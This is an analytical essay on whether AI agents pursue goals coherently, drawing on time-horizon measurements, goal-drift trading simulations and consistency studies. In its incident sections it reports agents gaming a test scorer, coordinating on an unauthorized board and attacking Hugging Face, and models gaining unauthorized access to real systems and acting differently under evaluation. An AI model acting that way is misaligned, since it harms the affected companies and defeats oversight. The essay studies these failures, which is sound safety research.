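A language model doing a long task with tools is the general-purpose system most like a game-playing agent. It acts, sees the result and acts again, and its early actions limit its later ones. In one simulation, models from 2025 kept to an assigned goal much better than a model from 2024. But agents still often fail tasks they have solved before, and many continue another agent's mistakes. In July 2026, a large group of agents spent days on a goal that nobody had assigned them.

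### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. There are over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an agent attempts each one six times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

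P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%. Both horizons measure difficulty, not working time, since agents usually finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first results for that model, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length raises the odds of failure by about 50%.

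Some gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would appear even if all tasks of the same length were equally hard, so a wide gap is not necessarily a sign of inconsistency. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake for every minute of a task's length, its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is then 32% of its 50% horizon, which for Opus 4.5 would be 1 hour 33 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is less than a third of this, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for the model. For example, it may lack a fact needed for a half-hour task but have all the knowledge needed for a five-hour one.

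Differences between tasks can produce a gap even when repeated runs of each task are consistent. Two agents could each succeed in half of their attempts at five-hour tasks, one by always solving the same half of the tasks and the other by solving every task half the time. METR's curve would show the same success rate for both, but on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.

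OpenAI's GPT-5 was between these extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that in six attempts at each task, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each of the mixed tasks half the time, differences between runs of the same task would account for a third of the variance in its results, and differences between tasks for two-thirds. The share due to runs could be larger, because an agent that solves a task only 90% of the time still has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six attempts.

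METR has had trouble keeping its tests hard enough for newer models. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, so older figures are not strictly comparable with newer ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

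METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Without a matching 80% horizon and results from repeated runs, that figure is only weak evidence about consistency.

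Critics doubt that the horizons show dependable performance. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that horizons at 80% success have grown at a similar rate but are much shorter, and that mistakes carry a penalty in few of METR's tasks. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

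The reason horizons have grown is better evidence about coherence than their length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This supports the argument that selection for long tasks makes agents more goal-directed. But Marcus credits much of the recent progress to the tools and software around the model. If he is right, the whole system may now be more goal-directed than the model inside it.

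### Five attempts at the same task

Rabanser and colleagues measured run-to-run consistency directly by having 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempt each task five times. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic.

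Outcome consistency was low for every model, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, and their results varied too. The differences in order would not matter if the results were always the same.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. The measure also gives high scores to reliable failure, which may partly explain the result. Over many runs, a model that solves each task 10% of the time scores 0.64, while a much more useful model that solves each task 60% of the time scores 0.04.

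Because each task has only five attempts, a model that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average rather than 0. A score near 0.2 can therefore mean that the model succeeded by chance.

### Pressure to change goals

When an agent fails a task, it is rarely clear whether it stopped pursuing its goal or lacked the skill to reach it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that makes the two easier to tell apart. A model manages a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The two goals require different investments, so each purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent receives news articles and emails that contain arguments for the other goal but no instruction to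 switch to it.

The researchers measured goal drift by comparing each run with a run without pressure:

goal drift = aligned share of budget without pressure − aligned share with pressure

If an agent spends 80% of its budget on shares that serve its goal when it is not under pressure, and 60% when it is, its drift is 0.2. If the percentage is higher under pressure, its drift counts as zero.

The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per test. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. A prompt that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal significantly reduced drift in every model.

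An agent with high drift can still pursue a single goal consistently, as when it is told to make a profit but puts nearly all its money into low-emission companies. The pressure caused the most drift when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which companies train their assistants to show. Some drift may therefore come from preferences the model learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke some instructions much more readily than others, and also names the model's values as a possible cause, along with pressure and accumulated context.

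In a harder version of the trading test, the agent had to pursue profit first and then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters. The agents tended to drift more by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

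To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was much lower in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. They also kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with meaningless text. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy patterns in their own record. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

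Copying its own earlier actions could also make an agent look more committed to its goal than it is. If its first few purchases serve the assigned goal, the agent can keep serving that goal under pressure just by repeating them. To tell whether it is pursuing the goal or only repeating itself, researchers have to test it in a situation where the goal requires different actions.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models in the same simulation. In some tests, a model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In another, the researchers rewrote the instructions partway through, so that the model's own record served the goal opposite to its new one.

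| Test | Kept to the current goal | Had difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 quarters of pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly |
| Taking over after a 32-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 | The other models did not consistently recover |
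| Instructions reversed after 15 quarters | The GPT and Gemini models, and Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without thinking |

Newer models appeared to have overcome goal drift in the first test, but in the others many of them kept to their goal only when the record in front of them was consistent with it. Most models also varied considerably between runs when they took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. After the temporary goal ended, models often identified the new goal and spent new money accordingly, but did not sell the old shares.

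A narrow agent can also keep to an old habit after its goal has moved, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. But its policy usually stays the same once training ends, whereas a language model's behaviour can change within a single task as its record grows. A test that begins with an empty record may therefore miss the problem.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. The paper's remedy is a second agent, trained by reinforcement learning, that watches the first and corrects it.

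### Simulated businesses and unused ability

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) is a longer test with less explicit pressure, in which agents run a simulated vending machine business. The paper cites OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's suggestion that language models lack the long-term coherence needed to work like human colleagues, and the test is meant to isolate that ability. Each part of the work was simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. This suggests that an agent can be capable of every step and still fail to run the business well over time.

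Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year, and its Arena version has several agents compete, each with its own machine. But *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, points out that it is hard to tell from final results why an agent succeeded or failed. Two agents could end the year with the same low balance, one because it forgot what it had ordered and the other because it misjudged demand. Only the first would have lost track of what it was doing. Newer tests therefore also measure progress during the task or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

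Everitt and colleagues try to distinguish lacking a skill from failing to use it by scoring a model against what its own abilities should allow. Suppose random choices would produce a 20-centimetre tower, and a model's skills at measuring and stacking blocks should allow it to build a 50-centimetre one. If it builds a 38-centimetre tower, it has gained 18 of the possible 30 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.6.

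They applied this approach to four main tasks with models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. This is stronger evidence than a low balance in Vending-Bench, because the score allows for limited ability. But the score may not fully separate ability from goal-directedness. A model may be good at measuring blocks and at stacking them, yet bad at combining the two skills. If the estimate of its abilities omits this weakness, a lack of skill will look like a lack of goal-directedness.

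### What reward training changes

If selection for competence makes systems coherent, reinforcement learning on long tasks should make language models better at pursuing goals. Two findings fit this prediction. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. In Menon and colleagues' first takeover test, reasoning models resisted drift better than standard ones. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which could explain both results.

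But these studies compare finished products, which can differ in size, training text and much else. Even comparing two versions of one product may not isolate the effect of reward training. Menon and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they class as a standard or hybrid model, with and without thinking. If both versions use the same trained network, they have had the same reward training, and the thinking version's success when the instructions changed would show the benefit of reasoning before acting. However, thinking did not help Sonnet recover after the temporary goal.

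Ajayi and colleagues came closer to the right design by comparing GLM-4.5 before and after post-training. However, they didn't separate reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training, and they measured preferences between statements, so their comparison doesn't show how reinforcement learning affects an agent's behavior over a long task.

A direct test would be to save copies of one model before, during and after reward training and run each copy through the same trading simulation, with the same prompt and tools. Researchers would also have to measure each copy's trading skill separately, because otherwise a copy that had learned to use the tools better would seem more committed to its goal. Ideally, the test would use several kinds of reward, since a model trained only to pass coding tests might become more persistent only at coding.

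METR's November 2026 results are consistent with such an uneven effect. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and maths, where software can check the answers, but is harder to use where success is ill-defined. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these failures may reflect poor judgement, since an agent can pursue a goal steadily and still produce something useless.

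### The July 2026 incident

The studies above mostly test whether agents stick to an assigned goal, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI kept pursuing one that nobody had assigned. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and each was supposed to work in isolation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

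Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer, the program that marks the answers, to accept their cheating.

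The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked. OpenAI had earlier said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Either aim would explain the break-in, just as "get the coin" and "go right" both explained the CoinRun agent's moves during training. The agents spent days working on the scorer, which favours the investigators' explanation, although stolen solutions could also have helped them pass.

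On either account, this looks like sustained pursuit of an unintended goal. The single aim of getting past the scorer helps explain days of varied and coordinated work. That is hard to reconcile with the view that language models misbehave only through unrelated mistakes.

It is less clear that any single agent had a stable goal of its own. The message board kept a shared record, so the group could continue the plan even if individual agents lost track of it. A newcomer reading the board was in much the same position as Menon and colleagues' models when they took over from an agent that had drifted from its goal. Some agents may have joined because they saw on the board that many others had.

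About 500 of the agents took no part in the attack, and a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one that declined because it judged the activity malicious. The group pursued its aim persistently even though its members were inconsistent with one another, so a low run-to-run consistency score would not have ruled out an attack like this one.

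The evidence about the agents' motives has limits. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what they were doing. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the investigators' statement that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Another reader on LessWrong still objected to the restrictive terms on which OpenAI had given the investigators access.

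The model may have learned this aim in training. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks rewards a model whenever the scorer accepts its answer, whether or not it did the task as intended. A model trained this way could learn to pursue the scorer's acceptance, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level. The incident doesn't show whether this explanation is right, or whether the same model would pursue such an aim in work without a scorer. METR has asked AI companies to investigate the motives behind their most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

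## What present measurements can show about future systems

Both Sohl-Dickstein and Hägele et al. expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Inferring this from today's measurements requires assuming that less coherent systems are less able to reach a goal, that tests would reveal an unwanted goal if a model had one, and that present trends will continue.

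### Less coherent but more effective

Sohl-Dickstein himself points out that a system could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He treats the capability that a system actually applies to a goal as roughly

effective capability = total capability × coherent fraction

where the coherent fraction is the share of its capabilities that it uses coherently. Suppose total capability rises from 1 to 10 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Effective capability then rises from 0.8 to 4, which is a fivefold increase. The system wastes more than half of what it can do and is still much better at reaching its goal than before.

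The same figures should concern anyone worried about accidents, because the capability that does not serve the goal grows 30-fold, from 0.2 to 6. The formula treats this remainder as harmless. If it worked directly against the goal, one would have to subtract it, and the result would fall from 0.6 to −2. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and nobody has measured total capability on a scale that would allow the multiplication. Everitt and colleagues' score is close to a coherent fraction, because it divides what a model achieves by what its abilities should allow, but it applies to one task with a stated goal.

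Inconsistency also matters less when a system can try again. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between succeeding in at least one of several attempts and succeeding in all of them. A system that succeeds in 60% of independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. An airline that uses the system to serve customers needs it to succeed every time, while someone using it to break into a computer network needs it to succeed only once.

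How much harm a system can do also depends on what people let it do. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that as systems become more capable, companies will use them more widely, give them more access and check their work less. Risk could then rise even if coherence stayed the same or fell.

### Goals that the tests do not cover

Testers can measure bias only against a known right answer, so they can miss a hidden goal if their tests leave out the situations where the model acts on it. Suppose a model pursues an unwanted goal only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks, drawn at random from the model's ordinary work, has about a 90% chance of missing that situation. In ten million tasks of actual use, the situation would come up about 1,000 times. Running each test task 30 times, as Hägele and colleagues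 did, gives a better estimate of variance but adds no new situations.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's tests before release had given no indication of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

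When Anthropic built such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. If a harmful run counts as 1 and a harmless run as 0, and 0 is the right answer, the error is 0.8 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so error-incoherence is only 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2. The failure was mostly systematic in that situation, but no earlier test could have recorded the bias because none had included the situation.

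A model that concealed its goal would be even harder to test. Anthropic warns that models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it. Reading a model's written reasoning only partly solves this problem. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model kept stating in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included, and about 50% after researchers removed it. Anthropic found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state, so this result doesn't show that the model was lying.

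Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that GPT-OSS-20B held a coarse internal map of the grid, including its own position and the goal's, and that its moves broadly fitted this map. This is useful evidence about goal-directedness that the moves alone can't provide. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had set the goal themselves, and they wouldn't know this if a model had a goal of its own.

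### When the reward is wrong

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

The first part is the model's failure to do what its training rewarded, and the second is the developers' failure to reward what they wanted. For example, a coding agent might have learned perfectly well to pass its tests, but its developers wanted working code and the tests missed some faults.

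Take a task whose answer is a number. The developers want 10, but a mistake in the reward makes 12 the best-paid answer.

| Model | Average answer | Variance | Error-incoherence, measured from 12 | Error-incoherence, measured from 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | 15 | 25 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Stronger | 12.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Perfectly trained | 12 | 0 | No error | 0 |

The stronger model's errors look less consistent than the weaker model's when a tester measures them from the rewarded answer, but far more consistent when the tester measures them from the intended one. Bias from the intended answer combines the model's average distance from the rewarded answer with the gap between the rewarded and intended answers, and these two parts can cancel. If the developers wanted 10 but training rewarded 12, a model that fell 2 short of the rewarded answer on average would show no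 bias from the intended one. More training would make the model worse by moving its average towards 12.

Hägele and colleagues believe that the rewards for their own tasks had no meaningful flaw of this kind, so their results cover the case where the training objective matches the intended one. They worry that when the objective is badly specified, the second part of bias will come to dominate, because variance and the first part both shrink towards zero as models become more capable.

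In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues limit their forecast of industrial accidents to goals that nobody trained the system to pursue. Their example of an accident is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They make a large exception for badly chosen goals that developers did train for, and say the coherent pursuit of these "remains a problem". How often advanced systems will fail in each way then depends on how often developers get their rewards wrong, which these experiments do not measure.

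Anthropic has some evidence about what bad rewards can do. It built a simplified simulation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and ran eight of its ordinary models in it, none of which carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38% of runs. By the same calculation as before, this version's error-incoherence is 0.62, so most of its error counts as variance even though its training seems to have caused the attacks. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a common cause that developers need to find. (The simulated attack was deliberately easy, so the test concerned willingness rather than skill.)

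The real incidents at Anthropic don't fit either type of failure well. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the company found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. The result came from persistence at the task rather than distraction, though the victims might well call it an accident. These cases can't show which kind of failure is more common, because Anthropic found them by searching for access to outside systems, and an agent that lost track of its task early would seldom have gained such access.

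### Reasons for the trends to continue

Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that errors vary more when models reason or act for longer. This is also the best reason to expect inconsistent failures in future systems, because people give better systems longer tasks. Once a model is consistent on one-hour jobs, users will start giving it ten-hour jobs, and its failures on those may vary as much as its earlier failures did on shorter ones. Users could therefore keep seeing inconsistent failures even as consistency on any fixed task improves.

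Random errors can also add up. Suppose each step pushes an agent off course by a random amount with a variance of 1. If nothing corrects these errors, the variance after 100 steps is 100.

Rabanser and colleagues found only a slight gain in reliability over two years of releases, which gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself. They suggest that developers may have to work on reliability directly.

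### Reasons for the trends to break

Developers could do just that. In the example of the agent pushed off course, suppose it removes half of its deviation before each new push. Its variance v then settles where

v = v/4 + 1

which gives 1.33, however long the task lasts. A modest ability to correct errors turns unlimited growth into a low ceiling, so a trend measured in agents without that ability is a poor guide to agents that have it. An agent can correct itself only towards what it takes to be the right course, though. If its reward was wrong, it would become more consistent around the wrong answer.

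Developers could also train for coherence directly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties for inconsistent probabilities and choices. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain. A bettor can bet half a unit against each. Whatever the weather, the bettor loses 0.2 on one bet and wins 0.3 on the other, so the model is certain to lose 0.1. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss that a bettor could impose with a total stake of one unit, and it is zero only if the probabilities are consistent. It can be calculated without knowing whether it will rain.

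The proposal is plausible because related training has already worked. Andrews cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts made a model's probabilities more consistent, although the training did not target consistency. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a particular attitude to risk and found that it applied the same attitude when choosing among investments it had never seen. But as Andrews stresses, a model can satisfy every rule of consistency and still have terrible beliefs and aims. If a model had the wrong goal, such training would make that goal easier to pursue.

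Whether the trend lasts may depend on its cause. A LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests that a model may lose track of something it read early on, fail to look for information it needs, or consider everything relevant and still choose badly. It predicts that the first cause explains most of the growth in inconsistency. Researchers could test this by repeating the important information just before the model decides. If the prediction is right, better memory might end the trend. The trading simulation by Arike and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because filler text of the same length usually caused much less drift than a phase of pursuing another goal.

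Training decisions can also reverse a trend from one model to the next. Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing a task. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the average rose from about 2.4 for Mythos Preview to 4 for Mythos 5, then fell to 1.6 for Mythos 5.1, when extrapolating from the first two scores would have predicted another rise.

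Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, when its average score for biased reasoning was 5.2, and trained it further with more tasks designed to teach the model where to stop. This copy then scored 2.8, while the released version scored 4.1. Biased reasoning is not one of the four senses of coherence, but this fairly direct comparison shows how much the choice of training tasks can change a model's behaviour without changing its size. Redwood Research expects future capabilities to come increasingly from reinforcement learning on long tasks, and thinks this will make serious misalignment more likely. If so, models from 2025 may not be representative of later ones.

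Teams of agents could behave more consistently than their members. If each of 101 copies of a model independently favours an unwanted plan with probability 0.6, and the group follows the majority, the group adopts the plan about 98% of the time. At probability 0.4, it adopts the plan about 2% of the time. Voting can therefore suppress an occasional mistake or turn a slight preference into near-certainty. Real copies share their training and often the same record of messages, so their choices are not independent and the effect would be weaker. Hägele and colleagues also cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as models improve, and voting can't remove a mistake that most members share.

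Sohl-Dickstein raises the related possibility that a corporation's internal rules direct its staff towards a more coherent goal than any of them could pursue alone. The shared message board in the July 2026 incident may have had a similar effect on agents. Trends in single models are weak evidence about groups like these, and somewhat better evidence about one agent working for a long time with little correction.

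### A matched test

Even a stable trend among language models would not show how they compare with narrow agents. A reasonable direct test would compare a general-purpose language model with a specialist trained by reward to play the game CoinRun. Testers would save copies of the specialist throughout its training and choose one that reaches the coin as often as the language model does on both easy and hard levels. Otherwise, a difference in skill could be mistaken for a difference in coherence.

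They would then run both systems many times from the same starting positions and measure run-to-run consistency. They could also apply MacDermott and colleagues' measure, using the same list of possible goals for both, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They would then move the coin, change the scenery or add useless objects, and repeat the measurements. Skill may fall by different amounts under the new conditions, so they would have to report skill separately.

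This comparison would still mix breadth with other differences, since a language model is usually larger and has learned from text. To isolate breadth, researchers could train networks of one fixed size on 1, 4, 16 or 64 games. Giving every network the same total training would leave the broad ones with less practice on each game, while giving every game the same training would leave them with more training in total, so researchers should try both and compare networks at equal skill. They could also train networks to imitate written records of games, some on one game and some on many, to separate the effect of breadth from the effect of learning by reward.

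The three views lead to different predictions:

| View | Usual conditions | Changed conditions | More breadth at equal size and skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems become less coherent | The specialist is more coherent | Both become less coherent, and the generalist stays behind | Coherence falls |
| Capable systems become more coherent | Little difference at equal skill | The system that keeps more of its skill is more coherent | No lasting fall, given enough reward training on long tasks |
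| The two kinds cannot be compared directly | The order depends on the measure | The order depends on which goals testers allow | Different measures move in different directions |

The first row's entry on breadth extends Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis, which is about intelligence. The third view would be less plausible if several measures, used with several reasonable lists of goals, all ranked the two systems in the same order.

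### Studies that come close

Several recent studies use parts of this design, but they measure success instead of coherence. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) varied the number of tasks used to train robot policies, then tested the policies on the training tasks, on familiar objects in new scenes and on six new objects. Researchers could use the same experiment to measure run-to-run consistency by repeating each trial and comparing the outcomes.

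*MARSHAL* (2025) comes closer to comparing narrow and broad training within games. It reports on language models trained by self-play, some on a single game and one on all the games at once. The model trained on all the games did well across the set, improving by 28.7% on a simplified form of poker. But the single-game models also began as language models, so none of the models was a narrow agent in the sense that AlphaZero is.

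Other work shows why testers have to match the skill of the models they compare. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robot model trained on 12 tasks beat a model trained on 100 when researchers tested both on those 12. Broader training may not always have this effect. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a generalist that predicts a mixture of tasks as well as possible also matches every specialist on its own task. A specialist can do worse on other tasks if it has learned to ignore distinctions they require. The theorem concerns ideal prediction, but real models have limited size and training.

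*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) tested trained agents and a language model agent in the same simulated network, which had a layout new to them. The language model agent won 95% of its runs. One of the trained agents, which used a method meant to help it adapt quickly, won 2.76%, about as often as random play. A gap this large makes it nearly impossible to compare the two agents' coherence, because the trained agent may have had a goal but lacked the skill to reach it.

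The closest match in measurement is *Beyond Accuracy*, which gave six language models checks that earlier researchers had used on chess engines. In one, the models scored 500 positions without pawns and then the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. The best model's two scores were within three pawns' worth of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. On four other checks, more accurate models were also more stable, except that the top two swapped places. Lack of skill could therefore explain much of the inconsistency.

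The study used the chess engine Stockfish as the reference. It can't show how much more consistent Stockfish is than the language models, because the researchers kept only the rotated pairs that Stockfish had scored nearly equally. Stockfish also did not learn by playing itself for reward, as AlphaZero did. A fairer version would use unfiltered positions and include a copy of Leela weak enough to match the language models' accuracy.
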